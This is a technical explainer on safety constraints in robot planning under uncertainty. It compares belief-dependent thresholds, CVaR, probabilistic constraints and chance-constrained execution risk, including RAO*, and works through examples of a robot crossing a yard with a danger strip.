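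Similarly, the robot may conclude from one reading that the right path is clear, then step onto that path and get a second reading that contradicts the first. The two readings cancel out, and the score drops from 0.999 to 0.5. This happens only about once in 500 times, but a strict requirement on every posterior applies however rare the case is. With a very informative sensor, the requirement can therefore be almost as severe as the support-based test it was meant to relax.

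Gaussian motion noise is a problem here, as it was for the support-based test, because an accurate reading from a position deep inside an obstacle would produce a dangerous posterior. Zhitnikov and Indelman note that a planner that kept simulating would eventually find such a posterior for every action it tried. They too truncate the noise's tails, arguing that a robot cannot teleport. Another solution, from their 2022 formulation, is to allow a small share of dangerous futures, set by a tolerance $\epsilon$.

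The strict requirement makes most sense when the robot can still be harmed after the reading. For example, a robot on thin ice may be unharmed so far but needs to get off, so it should act differently when it believes it is probably on thin ice than when it believes it is probably on land. If entering the failure set harms the robot immediately, limiting the probability of entry is closer to what the designer cares about.

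### How bad as well as how likely

Suppose two beliefs each assign probability 0.10 to the robot being in the strip. If it is there, it is 10 centimetres past the edge under the first belief and 2 metres past it under the second. The second belief may be much worse, but both have a 0.90 probability of safety because that probability does not depend on where in the failure set the robot might be.

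For this reason, Zhitnikov and Indelman also propose a score based on the distance from the state to the nearest safe point, which is zero if the robot is safe. They apply *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) to this distance. CVaR is roughly the average distance in the worst cases, where a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the share of cases that count as the worst. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it is the mean of the worst fifth. At $\alpha = 1$, it is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, it approaches the largest possible distance.

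Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost with Performance Guarantees*, use a general definition that also works when a single outcome lies partly inside the tail and partly outside it. For a random cost $C$,

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \inf_{w} \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - w, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

In the example, half of the worst fifth of cases are in the strip and half are on safe ground, so the CVaR of the distance is 5 centimetres under the first belief and 1 metre under the second. A limit of half a metre makes only the second belief dangerous. The safety score has to be high for safe beliefs, so it is the negative of CVaR, with $\delta = -0.5$. With several obstacles, Zhitnikov and Indelman apply the test to each one separately.

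The simpler *value at risk* (VaR), which is the cost at the edge of the tail, would not distinguish these two beliefs. It is zero for both because the robot is on safe ground in more than 80% of cases. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees and Novel CVaR Bounds* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) gives another reason to prefer CVaR, namely that it is a *coherent* risk measure. Among other things, this means that the risk of two costs together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks, a rule that VaR can violate.

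Zhitnikov and Indelman argue that a CVaR limit catches a failure that is very bad but improbable, but it does so only if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the robot is 2 metres inside the strip with probability 0.001, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is only 1 centimetre, and the belief easily passes. Catching such a case requires a much smaller $\alpha$, which leaves very few particles in the tail. With 200 equally weighted particles and $\alpha = 0.01$, the planner would judge a belief by its two worst particles.

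### Where the theorem fails

Zhitnikov and Indelman prove their theorem only for the probability of safety, but their planner applies the same test to the propagated belief for any score. The theorem is false for CVaR, because every posterior can be safe while the propagated belief is dangerous. The following counterexample was calculated for this comparison and does not come from their papers.

Let the cost be how many metres the robot is inside the strip, and let $\alpha = 0.5$, so that CVaR is the mean cost over the worst half of outcomes. After some action, the robot is 1 metre inside with probability 0.5, 2 metres inside with probability 0.125, and outside with probability 0.375. A sensor then reports whether the robot is exactly 1 metre inside, and each answer has probability 0.5.

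- If the answer is yes, the cost is certainly 1, and so is its CVaR.
- If the answer is no, the cost is 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. The worst half consists equally of twos and zeros, so the CVaR is again 1.
- Before the answer, the worst half of the probability contains all 0.125 of the cases that cost 2 and 0.375 of those that cost 1. The CVaR is $(0.125 \times 2 + 0.375 \times 1)/0.5 = 1.25$.

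With a limit of 1.1, the propagated belief is dangerous but both posteriors are safe, even though the two posteriors together contain exactly the same possibilities as the propagated belief. After a "no", there are too few harmful cases to fill the worst half, so it has to include some harmless ones. Before the answer, cases with a cost of 1 can fill those places.

The theorem holds for a score and threshold exactly when the set of safe beliefs is convex, meaning that any mixture of safe beliefs is also safe. The set is convex when the score is the probability of safety or any expected cost. It is not convex in general for CVaR, because the CVaR of a mixture is at least the average of the separate CVaRs and can be higher.

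A planner with a CVaR score can still test the propagated belief, but this adds a requirement beyond the safety of the posteriors. A failed test no longer proves that a dangerous posterior exists, so the planner may be too cautious and reject an action even when all its posteriors are safe. A designer who wants to constrain only the posteriors should omit this test, as Zhitnikov and Indelman's formulation allows.

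### CVaR planners in 2026

In recent work, Pariente and Indelman use CVaR to choose between policies instead of setting a threshold for beliefs. *Static* CVaR applies to the total cost of a run, so the planner favors policies that keep the cost of the worst runs low. *Iterated* CVaR, which they used in a planner earlier in 2026, applies at each step to the beliefs that might come next. Both methods first average the immediate cost over the states in the current belief, which can hide a few very bad states among many good ones.

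Their third version, Pariente and Indelman explain, applies CVaR to that immediate cost:

$$c_{\alpha}(b, a) = \text{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[c(x, a)\big], \qquad x \text{ distributed according to } b.$$

The planner then minimises the expected total of these costs over time, as usual. Only the cost calculation changes, so existing planners need no redesign. Pariente and Indelman added the new calculation to two Monte Carlo tree search planners and tested them on four simulated problems, with $\alpha = 0.1$, 200 particles and 500 runs per planner on each problem. The table gives the averages for POMCPOW, one of the two planners.

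| Problem and measure | Standard planner | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: obstacle hits | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object: collisions | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Pushing an object: runs that reached the goal | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| Laser tag: steps in danger areas | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pac-Man: collisions with ghosts | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Both CVaR versions were safer than the standard planner on all four problems. In laser tag, a step in a danger area earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so a planner that maximizes only the average gains nothing by avoiding these areas.

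The comparison between the two CVaR versions is less clear. Pariente and Indelman emphasise that the new version does well more consistently, and with the other planner, PFT-DPW, it had the fewest dangerous encounters on every problem. But with POMCPOW, the iterated version hit fewer obstacles in the navigation problem. In the object-pushing problem, the iterated version reached the goal more than twice as often but had about a third more collisions. The object has to pass close to an obstacle, and the new version often made a detour or gave up. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of $\alpha$ and expect that a larger value would lead to more completed runs but somewhat less safety.

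The tests also do not isolate the risk that comes from not knowing the state. All four problems have random penalties, so even a robot that knew exactly where it was would face some very bad outcomes. Part of the improvement may come from avoiding those outcomes.

The new version has a clearer advantage in its error bounds. For a given set of particles, the planner can calculate the CVaR of the immediate cost exactly, so the error from sampling future beliefs does not depend on $\alpha$. The error from representing the belief by particles contains a factor of $1/\alpha$, but only once. For iterated CVaR, this factor can multiply at every step. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the new version's factor is 10, while that of iterated CVaR can reach 10 billion over ten steps, which makes its bound useless. However, the proofs cover only simpler sampling methods, not the planners in the table, and Pariente and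 Indelman leave tree search with adaptive sampling to future work. They also used 200 particles, fewer than their sufficient condition requires.

Pariente and Indelman speed up planning with static CVaR in the other paper. Simulating many possible runs is slow, so they replace the model of the world or the sensor with a faster one and calculate how far the resulting CVaR could be from the CVaR under the original model. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the risk of each action. If the lower bound for one action is above the upper bound for another, the planner can drop the first without simulating it in the original model. The bounds hold with a chosen probability and become tighter as the two models become more alike.

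An action that the planner drops in this way is worse than some alternative, but it may not be dangerous. High risk alone doesn't rule out an action either, because the planner would still take the least risky action if all of them were terrible. The same is true of planners that use CVaR in the immediate cost. These planners are more averse to bad outcomes than one that minimises average cost, but a designer who wants some beliefs to be off limits still needs a threshold.

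## Dangerous actions and the safe action set

A threshold on the safety score separates safe beliefs from dangerous ones, but a planner chooses among actions, and one action can lead to many beliefs. Zhitnikov and Indelman judge an action by two numbers. The threshold $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable safety score for a belief, and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable share of possible futures in which some belief scores below $\delta$.

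### The probabilistic constraint

Suppose the planner looks $L$ steps ahead. A *future* is one possible course of actions and observations over those steps, with the beliefs $b_1, \ldots, b_L$ that result. Let $c$ be 1 if every belief in the future is safe, including the present one, and 0 otherwise. Zhitnikov and Indelman write it as a product:

$$c = \prod_{\ell=0}^{L} \mathbf{1}[\varphi(b_\ell) \ge \delta].$$

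Each factor is 1 for a safe belief and 0 for a dangerous one, so a single dangerous belief makes the whole product zero. The *probabilistic constraint* on an action $a_0$, followed by a policy $\pi$, is

$$P(c = 1 \mid b_0, a_0, \pi) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

*Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) describes $\delta$ as an interior condition on a single future and $\epsilon$ as an exterior condition on the share of futures that meet it. The constraint counts the futures that fail but doesn't measure how badly they fail, so a future in which one belief scores just under $\delta$ counts the same as one in which every belief scores close to zero.

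The same probability also has a recursive form, which works one step at a time. Write $s_t(b, a)$ for the probability that $b$ and all beliefs in the next $t$ steps are safe if the robot takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Then

$$s_t(b, a) = \mathbf{1}[\varphi(b) \ge \delta] \sum_z P(z \mid b, a)\, s_{t-1}(b'), \qquad s_t(b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid b)\, s_t(b, a),$$

and at the end of the horizon $s_0(b) = \mathbf{1}[\varphi(b) \ge \delta]$. The constraint is $s_L(b_0, a_0) \ge 1 - \epsilon$.

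When $\epsilon = 0$, the recursion implies that the constraint holds at the root only if it also holds from every belief the robot can reach under the policy, because an average of probabilities can equal one only if each of them does. Zhitnikov and Indelman consider this an important advantage, because a robot that replans after every step will impose the same constraint again, and the current plan already accounts for this. In their 2025 paper, they fix $\epsilon$ at zero throughout the main search and add a test of the propagated belief to each factor.

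### The definition

Definition 1 of the 2025 paper calls an action at a place $h$ in the search tree *dangerous* if

$$\hat{P}(c = 1 \mid b_0, a_0, \pi) < 1.$$

The hat marks an estimate that the planner makes from the beliefs in its tree so far. The estimate weights the simulated observations that follow an action equally, and it weights later actions by how often the search has tried them. All the weights are positive, so the estimate equals one only if every belief in that part of the tree is safe. The planner therefore only has to check each new belief as the tree grows, without computing the average.

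Corollary 1, which is a second definition more than a consequence of the first, calls an action *safe* if it is not dangerous and the policy goes on to take only safe actions. In symbols, $\hat{P}(c = 1 \mid b(h), a, \pi) = 1$ must hold at every later history $h$ that the policy can lead to. The *safe action set* at a place in the tree contains the actions that pass:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{safe}}(h) = \{a : \hat{P}(c = 1 \mid b(h), a, \pi) = 1\}.$$

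With a positive tolerance, as in the 2022 paper, the condition becomes $\hat{P} \ge 1 - \epsilon$.

Zhitnikov and Indelman stress that they call an action dangerous if it is "believed to be dangerous". Whether an action is dangerous therefore depends on the robot's beliefs, so two robots in the same place can have different safe action sets if they have made different observations. Most of a robot's actions may count as dangerous until it has worked out where it is, even if it is far from every obstacle. A fatal action may also count as safe if the robot is confident but wrong about its position.

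### The robot's verdicts

In the yard, with $\delta = 0.85$ and a look-ahead of one step, the only dangerous belief is the one that follows the short path and a bump, which has a score of 0.53. The short path therefore keeps every belief safe with probability 0.83.

| Action | Probability that every belief is safe | Verdict at $\epsilon = 0$ | Verdict at $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0.83 | dangerous | safe |
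| Long path | 1 | safe | safe |
| Wait | 1 | safe | safe |

With no tolerance, the safe action set contains the long path and waiting. The long path is worth 15 more than waiting, so the robot takes it and crosses the yard, which the support-based test never allowed. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the short path returns to the set because 0.83 is at least 0.8, and the robot takes it because it is worth 10 more than the long path.

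The tolerance limits the probability of reaching a dangerous belief, not the probability of harm. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the robot accepts a 17% chance of a dangerous belief, but its chance of ending in the strip is 10%.

In a variation from the 2023 paper, Zhitnikov and Indelman leave $\delta$ free and look for the action sequence that can meet the highest $\delta$ with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. They apply this to the total information that a robot gains, but the calculation also works for safety. If the planner tests only posterior beliefs, the highest $\delta$ that the short path can meet is 0.53 at $\epsilon = 0$ and 0.976 at $\epsilon = 0.2$. The probability of a bump is less than 0.2, so at the higher tolerance the planner can ignore bumps altogether. The highest $\delta$ would still be 0.976 if a bump meant certain disaster, because it is a value at risk and does not depend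 on how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are.

Testing the propagated belief as well would partly correct this. Every future of the short path passes through the same propagated belief, which has a score of 0.90, so at $\delta = 0.95$ they all fail and the action is dangerous at any tolerance below 1. When the score is the probability of safety and $\epsilon = 0$, the theorem on propagated beliefs implies that the extra test doesn't change the true verdict. With a positive tolerance, the test is a separate requirement, and a designer has to decide whether to impose it.

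A positive tolerance also causes problems when the robot replans. The full tolerance applies again in every planning session, so if the robot makes ten independent crossings by the short path, each within the limit, it has an 84% chance of at least one dangerous belief. After a bump, the robot's present belief is dangerous, with a score of 0.53. The product $c$ includes this belief, so $c$ is zero whatever the robot does next, and no action satisfies the constraint. The 2022 algorithms avoid this by assuming that the present belief is safe, but with a positive tolerance, the planner may have allowed an action that made this assumption false.

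### What the robot would do next

An action can be dangerous because of what the planner expects the robot to do afterwards. Suppose the yard robot plans two steps ahead and considers waiting first, which cannot harm it. From the belief after waiting, the search has tried the short path five times, the long path three times and waiting twice, and one of the five simulated readings on the short path was a bump. The estimate for waiting is then

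$$0.5 \times \tfrac{4}{5} + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.9.$$

This is below one, so by Definition 1 waiting is dangerous. If the planner removes the short path from the second step, leaving only the long path and waiting, the estimate for the first wait rises to one. The danger came from taking the short path later, and in Corollary 1 waiting is evaluated under a policy that no longer does so.

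The length of the look-ahead matters too. One step ahead, the long path is safe at $\delta = 0.85$, though only just, with a score of 0.86 after a bump. But suppose the robot then stays where it is and feels a second bump. Its score drops to

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.1^2}{0.98 \times 0.1^2 + 0.02 \times 0.8^2} \approx 0.43.$$

Two bumps in a row have a probability of only about 2.3%, but at $\epsilon = 0$ this makes the long path dangerous if the robot plans to stop at its end. If the robot could instead move from there to ground it knows is clear, the long path would again be safe as the start of that plan.

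A longer look-ahead finds more of these cases but takes longer to compute, and planners often save time by using longer steps. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) criticises online planners for handling reward and safety in a single tree search, since safety often needs frequent small corrections, while reward benefits from long horizons with coarse steps. The criticism also applies to the definition of a dangerous action, because the constraint tests beliefs only at the steps of the tree. A robot that crosses a danger strip in a single step could therefore pass every test.

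### What the tree can miss

The definition uses the tree's estimate because the planner cannot simulate every future. If none of the simulated readings is a bump, the planner will classify the short path as safe. The probability of this is $0.83^n$ for $n$ independent readings, or 39% for five readings, 16% for ten and 2.4% for twenty.

If an action leads to a dangerous belief in only one future out of a hundred, the planner needs 299 simulated readings to have a 95% chance of finding it. The search adds new readings slowly because it also has to revisit old ones to improve its reward estimates. In the version of the algorithm for which Zhitnikov and Indelman prove convergence, the $k$-th reading under an action appears on visit number $k^{1/\alpha}$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1/2$, ten different readings take 100 visits and twenty take 400. Actions several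 steps ahead get only a fraction of the visits, so the planner is most likely to miss dangers there.

Zhitnikov and Indelman claim safety only with respect to the tree built so far, which is accurate but weaker than it may sound. When the planner stops, every belief in its tree is safe, whether it has run three simulations or three million. The paper proves that the reward estimates converge at an exponential rate, but it gives no rate for the constraint, so it doesn't establish how quickly the safety verdicts become correct. It also assumes that if the constraint estimate converges, it converges to the right value.

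Missing observations can only make an action look too safe, but errors in the particles can also make it look too dangerous. After the long path and a bump, the exact score is 0.86. With 500 independent particles, a number that Zhitnikov and Indelman use in two of their simulated problems, the estimated score would fall below 0.85 about a quarter of the time. One such failure is enough to reject the action, so if the planner drew fresh particles for each of twenty simulated readings, it would wrongly reject the long path more than 40% of the time. Extra readings reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. Only more particles, or a threshold further from the score, would help with both.

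### Accepting or rejecting an action early

With a positive tolerance, one dangerous belief doesn't settle the matter and the planner has to count. But it can often stop counting early. Suppose it intends to simulate $m$ futures and has so far found $s$ safe ones and $u$ unsafe ones. Whatever the remaining futures turn out to be, the final share of safe futures must satisfy

$$\frac{s}{m} \le \text{final share} \le 1 - \frac{u}{m}.$$

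The planner can accept the action as soon as the lower bound reaches $1 - \epsilon$, and reject it as soon as the upper bound falls below $1 - \epsilon$. With $m = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, it accepts after 8 safe futures and rejects after 3 unsafe ones.

The 2022 paper's formula for acceptance, $\lceil m(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, correctly gives 8. Its printed formula for rejection, $\lfloor m\epsilon \rfloor$, gives 2, which appears to be a slip. After two unsafe futures, the other eight could still all be safe, and a share of exactly 0.8 satisfies the constraint. The paper's own inequality requires the upper bound to be strictly below $1 - \epsilon$, so the count should be $\lfloor m\epsilon \rfloor + 1$. Under the printed formula, an action with eight safe and two unsafe futures would pass only if all eight safe ones came before the second unsafe one. The slip can make a planner too strict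 but never too lax. At $\epsilon = 0$ the formula gives zero, so the planner would reject every action before simulating anything. The paper's separate algorithm for $\epsilon = 0$ avoids this because it doesn't use the formula and instead rejects an action at the first dangerous belief.

The saving depends on the action. For the short path, the planner would need an average of 8.7 futures to decide, not much fewer than 10. For an action that is unsafe in four out of five futures, it would need about 4. At $\epsilon = 0$, the planner can reject an action after a single failure, but it can accept one only after checking every future, because the last one might fail.

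Larger savings are possible in a tree, where many futures share the same early beliefs. Suppose a policy faces three simulated observations at each of four steps, which makes 81 futures. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the planner can reject the policy once 17 of them are unsafe. A dangerous belief after the first step lies on 27 futures, which is enough to reject the policy. A dangerous belief after the second step lies on only 9, so Zhitnikov and Indelman let the search continue below that belief and subtract 9 from the number of further failures needed for rejection.

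They describe this method as exact, and it is in the sense that it always gives the verdict that all $m$ futures would have given. But those $m$ futures may still be a poor sample. The short path keeps the planner's beliefs safe with probability 0.83, which satisfies the constraint at $\epsilon = 0.2$, but a planner that simulates ten futures would reject it 23% of the time. An action that keeps beliefs safe with probability 0.75 violates the constraint, and the same planner would accept it 53% of the time. Ten futures are too few to tell 0.75 from 0.83, whether or not the planner stops early.

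### When no action is left

The definition allows the safe action set to be empty. At each belief in the tree, the 2022 algorithm for $\epsilon = 0$ starts with no chosen action and a value of minus infinity. If every action fails, the algorithm passes that value up the tree, which rules out the action that led to that belief. The deletion procedure for visible states similarly removes a state with no safe action. If every action fails at the root, the algorithm returns "Null", and the designer has to decide what the robot does.

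The robot can reach such a position even if all its earlier actions were safe. The safe set for visible states is computed over an infinite horizon, which guarantees that an allowed action always remains. A search tree, however, covers only $L$ steps, and with a continuous sensor the real reading will almost never match a simulated one, so the next planning session starts from a belief that the last one did not test.

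In the 2025 paper, Zhitnikov and Indelman rely on an action that does nothing. They ask the designer to ensure that the search tries a safe action first, such as this one. In the worst case, the planner removes every other action and the robot stays where it is, which they see as the right outcome when the goal cannot be reached.

But one of their simulations shows that doing nothing can fail the test. A robot was building a map while moving among many tiny obstacles. In one run, the search reached a belief from which it rejected every action, including staying put. Some of the robot's particles already lay inside obstacles. Their share was small enough for the belief to pass at first, but staying put left them there, and a new simulated observation then gave them more weight. The yard robot has the same problem when it stops after the long path and feels a second bump.

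Their remedy is to discard the particles inside obstacles before the planner simulates the next action. If entering an obstacle would have disabled the robot, a robot that is still working must be outside every obstacle. With this change, staying put was safe again. For the yard robot, the score after a bump would rise from 0.86 to 1 before the next step, and a second bump would no longer matter.

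This works if harm is immediate and obvious. The robot on thin ice keeps working, and if it deletes the possibility that it is in danger, it loses its reason to leave. Staying put must also be harmless, which is plausible for a vacuum cleaner in an empty room but not for a drone in flight or a car in moving traffic. If obstacles can move, a position that is safe now may be inside the failure set one step later. In these cases the designer needs another fallback, such as taking the action with the highest estimated probability of keeping every belief safe. Zhitnikov and Indelman use that rule in the quick simulated continuations that give a new belief its first value estimate, but not to choose the robot's actual actions.

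### Noise without bounds

Unbounded motion noise can also empty the safe set, because at $\epsilon = 0$ any chance of a dangerous belief, however small, rules an action out. The longer the planner runs, the more readings it simulates and the more likely it is to find such a belief, so a faster computer would leave the robot with fewer actions. If one simulated reading in 10,000 leads to a dangerous belief, the action has a 99% chance of staying in the set after 100 readings and almost no chance after 100,000.

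Control theorists have run into the same difficulty. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) notes that methods for building safe controllers for noise-free systems don't apply when disturbances have infinite tails, and describes work that instead limits the probability of leaving the safe region. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) uses a toy example to refute a 2021 paper's guarantee of safety with probability one. It also proves that a related method does keep a noisy system safe with probability one, so unbounded noise doesn't always make this impossible. However, it links that result to unbounded controls, which a real robot's motors can't provide.

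Zhitnikov and Indelman cut off the tails of the motion noise and require a bounded initial belief. They place no such limit on the sensor, so an extreme reading can still make a belief dangerous. Suppose the yard robot's sensor returns a number instead of a bump, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 around a mean of 1 inside the strip and 0 outside it. After the long path, any reading above about 2.66 brings the score below 0.85. Such readings have a probability of about 0.5%, so the planner would probably miss them in 20 simulations, but 1,000 simulations would almost certainly include at least one. A lower $\delta$ would only raise the cut-off, because as long as the robot has any chance of being in the strip, some reading is high enough to make its belief dangerous.

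With this sensor and no tolerance, a planner that ran long enough would reject every action that could end in the strip, for any positive $\delta$. This would be equivalent to the support-based test, so the robot would wait. A tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.01$ would let the robot take the long path, but the planner would have to simulate at least 100 futures before it could allow even one of them to fail.

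## Chance constraints and execution risk

The tolerance $\epsilon$ limits how often the robot's beliefs become dangerous. A designer who mainly wants the robot to stay out of the strip can limit the probability of entering it instead. This is a *chance constraint*. Zhitnikov and Indelman acknowledge that most work on constrained online planning under uncertainty uses chance constraints.

A chance-constrained POMDP adds two things to the ordinary model: a failure set $F$ and a bound $\Delta$ between 0 and 1. The planner then solves

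$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(x_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le L \mid b_0, \pi) \le \Delta.$$

The probability on the left is the *execution risk* of the policy, written $\text{er}(b_0, \pi)$. Moss and colleagues use a slightly more general definition, in which the failure set contains state-action pairs and there is no last step.

The words "for some $t$" mean that a run counts as one failure however long the robot stays in the strip. By contrast, suppose we limit expected cost and charge one unit for each step in the strip. If the yard robot takes the short path and then stays put for a second step, its probability of entering the strip is 0.10, but its expected cost is 0.2. At a limit of 0.15, the chance constraint allows this plan and the cost constraint forbids it. Any plan that meets the cost constraint also meets the chance constraint at the same limit,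 because a run that enters the strip costs at least one unit. However, the cost constraint can exclude policies that the designer would have accepted.

### Execution risk, one step at a time

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived execution risk for POMDPs and built a planner, RAO\*, that keeps it within the bound. The derivation starts from the fact that a run can fail in two ways. Either the robot is in the failure set now, or it is outside now and enters later. Write $r(b)$ for the probability, under belief $b$, that the state is in $F$. With $t$ steps to go and $a$ the action that the policy takes at $b$,

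$$\text{er}_t(b, \pi) = r(b) + (1 - r(b)) \sum_z P(z \mid b^{\text{safe}}, a)\, \text{er}_{t-1}(\bar{b}_z, \pi), \qquad \text{er}_0(b, \pi) = r(b).$$

Here $b^{\text{safe}}$ is the belief of a robot that has survived so far. The planner computes it by setting the probability of every state in $F$ to zero and rescaling the rest. The belief $\bar{b}_z$ is the posterior after such a robot takes action $a$ and observes $z$.

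The yard robot knows that it starts on safe ground, so $r(b_0) = 0$ and $b_0^{\text{safe}} = b_0$. After the short path, it feels a bump with probability 0.17 and is then in the strip with probability 0.47. Without a bump, it is in the strip with probability 0.024. The execution risk over one step is therefore

$$0.17 \times 0.47 + 0.83 \times 0.024 \approx 0.10.$$

At $\Delta = 0.15$ the short path is acceptable, and the robot takes it because it is worth the most. At $\Delta = 0.05$ the robot has to take the long path, and below 0.02 it waits.

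The result is the same 0.10 as in the table of actions, so the sensor made no difference. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that the readings cancel out like this for any fixed sequence of actions. A reading affects execution risk only if it changes what the robot does. In the earlier case where the strip lies across either the left path or the right one, a robot that picks a path blindly has an execution risk of 0.5. If it instead follows a reading from a sensor that errs once in a thousand readings, its risk is 0.001. A better sensor can't raise the lowest achievable risk, because the robot can ignore the extra information.

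### Counting only the runs that have survived

The recursion uses $b^{\text{safe}}$ because the factor $1 - r(b)$ covers only the runs that have not yet failed. If the planner used the ordinary belief, it could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Suppose one of two floor tiles hides a trap, with equal odds. A robot that steps on the left tile and then the right one is certain to hit the trap. The recursion correctly gives this risk as $0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$, because a robot that survives the left tile knows the trap is under the right one. Treating the two steps as independent, each with a 0.5 probability of hitting the trap, would give $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

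The opposite error occurs if the yard robot takes the short path and then stays where it is. It is in the strip at both steps or at neither, so its execution risk is still 0.10. If the planner used the ordinary belief at the second step, it would count some failures twice, get a risk of 0.16, and reject the plan at $\Delta = 0.15$.

In their planner ConstrainedZero, Moss and colleagues use the simpler formula, $p + (1 - p)p'$, where $p$ is the immediate failure probability and $p'$ is a learned estimate of the probability of later failure. They state in the derivation that this assumes independence. For the two tiles, the formula gives 0.75.

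Survival also changes the probabilities of later observations. After the robot takes the short path and senses a bump, its ordinary belief gives a 0.43 probability of sensing a second bump if it stays where it is. But a robot that has survived is outside the strip, where the sensor reports a bump with probability 0.10. The branch that follows a second bump should therefore have a weight of 0.43 in the reward calculation and 0.10 in the risk calculation.

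If the list of observations is finite, the planner can go through all of them and attach both weights to each. With a continuous sensor, it has to sample. Zhitnikov and Indelman use *importance sampling* to calculate both reward and risk from one tree. They draw readings at their ordinary probabilities, then multiply each reading's contribution to the risk calculation by the ratio of its probability in that calculation to its ordinary probability. In the example, a second bump gets a factor of $0.10/0.43 \approx 0.23$, and silence gets $0.90/0.57 \approx 1.58$.

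The planner must still track two beliefs along each branch, one for all runs and one for the survivors, and choose the same action for both because there is only one robot. Removing the failed particles can leave very few in the survivors' belief, so Zhitnikov and Indelman resample the safe ones to restore the original number. Their faster version also uses the survivors' belief for the reward. This avoids the reweighting but changes what the planner maximises, and they analyse the error only for two steps ahead, assuming the robot receives the most likely observation.

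### How RAO\* searches

RAO\* is a *heuristic forward search* method, which starts from the current belief and uses estimates to decide which futures to examine. It gives each unexamined belief two optimistic estimates. The *reward heuristic* is at least as high as any reward the robot could still earn from there. The *risk heuristic* is no higher than the execution risk the robot would still face. The simplest risk heuristic is the immediate risk $r(b)$, since later actions can't undo a failure that has already happened.

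1. Start with a graph that contains only the present belief.
2. Find the policy that looks best on current estimates, and pick a belief on it that the search has not yet expanded. For each action there, add the beliefs that could follow, one for each observation.
3. Work out how much risk each new belief may carry. If the risk heuristic for one of them is already higher than that, drop the action.
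4. Go back up to the root and update the estimated reward and risk of each earlier belief. At each one, choose again the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated risk is acceptable.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the best policy has no unexpanded beliefs left.

At that point the estimates for the chosen policy are exact. No alternative has a higher optimistic reward estimate, so none can be better.

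Step 3 comes from turning the recursion around. Suppose the robot may take a total risk of $\Delta$ from belief $b$. After subtracting the immediate risk, the runs that survive may fail later with probability at most $(\Delta - r(b))/(1 - r(b))$. Write $w_i$ for the probability of observation $i$ given survival, and $h_j$ for the risk heuristic on branch $j$. The most that branch $i$ may carry is then

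$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\left( \frac{\Delta - r(b)}{1 - r(b)} - \sum_{j \ne i} w_j h_j \right).$$

For the short path at $\Delta = 0.15$, the branch without a bump gets a bound of $(0.15 - 0.08)/0.83 \approx 0.084$, and the branch after a bump gets $(0.15 - 0.02)/0.17 \approx 0.76$. The second bound is high because bumps are rare, so even a large risk after one adds little to the total.

When the planner has just added the branches, comparing each one with its own bound repeats the same test. Multiplying both sides by $w_i$ gives $\sum_j w_j h_j \le (\Delta - r(b))/(1 - r(b))$ for every branch, which checks that the action's optimistic total risk is within the limit. The separate bounds become useful one level further down, where the planner needs to know how much risk it can still take on a particular branch.

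Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO\* on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents. Three years later, *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) called it the state of the art and described work to add actions of varying duration, which the original model does not allow. RAO\* handles only discrete states, actions and observations. According to Moss and colleagues, a 2018 successor, iRAO\*, extended it to several agents and to continuous states and actions. In *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Jasour and colleagues apply the same chance-constrained model to a vehicle among others that it does not control and that can choose their own manoeuvres.

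### Why an action that passes needs another check

The test in step 3 uses an optimistic estimate of an action's risk, so an action that fails is certain to break the chance constraint, but one that passes may still break it.

Suppose the robot's first move is safe, two readings can follow with equal probability, and $\Delta = 0.10$. Neither branch has any immediate risk, so each gets a bound of $0.10/0.5 = 0.20$. On each branch, the only next move has a 0.15 chance of ending in the strip. Each branch is within its bound, but the whole plan has a risk of $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.15$, which exceeds $\Delta$. The calculation allowed each branch the full $\Delta$ by assuming that the other had no risk.

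The planner therefore has to add up the actual risk on its way back to the root and test it again. Zhitnikov and Indelman consider this a serious drawback. Their test at $\epsilon = 0$ needs no second pass because it applies the same condition to each belief separately, so risk in one branch doesn't reduce the risk allowed in another.

The shared limit also makes the search harder. Suppose that on each branch the robot can choose between the risky move and a safe but less rewarding one. The limit allows the risky move on one branch (total risk 0.075) but not on both, so the planner has to make the two choices together. With many branches, it may have to compare a very large number of combinations. *Vulcan* (2018) points out that RAO\* must in the worst case recompute the best policy each time it adds to the tree, and can end up going through every possible policy. It also notes that good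 heuristics are hard to design for an unfamiliar environment. Vulcan itself is a Monte Carlo planner for visible states and doesn't need such heuristics.

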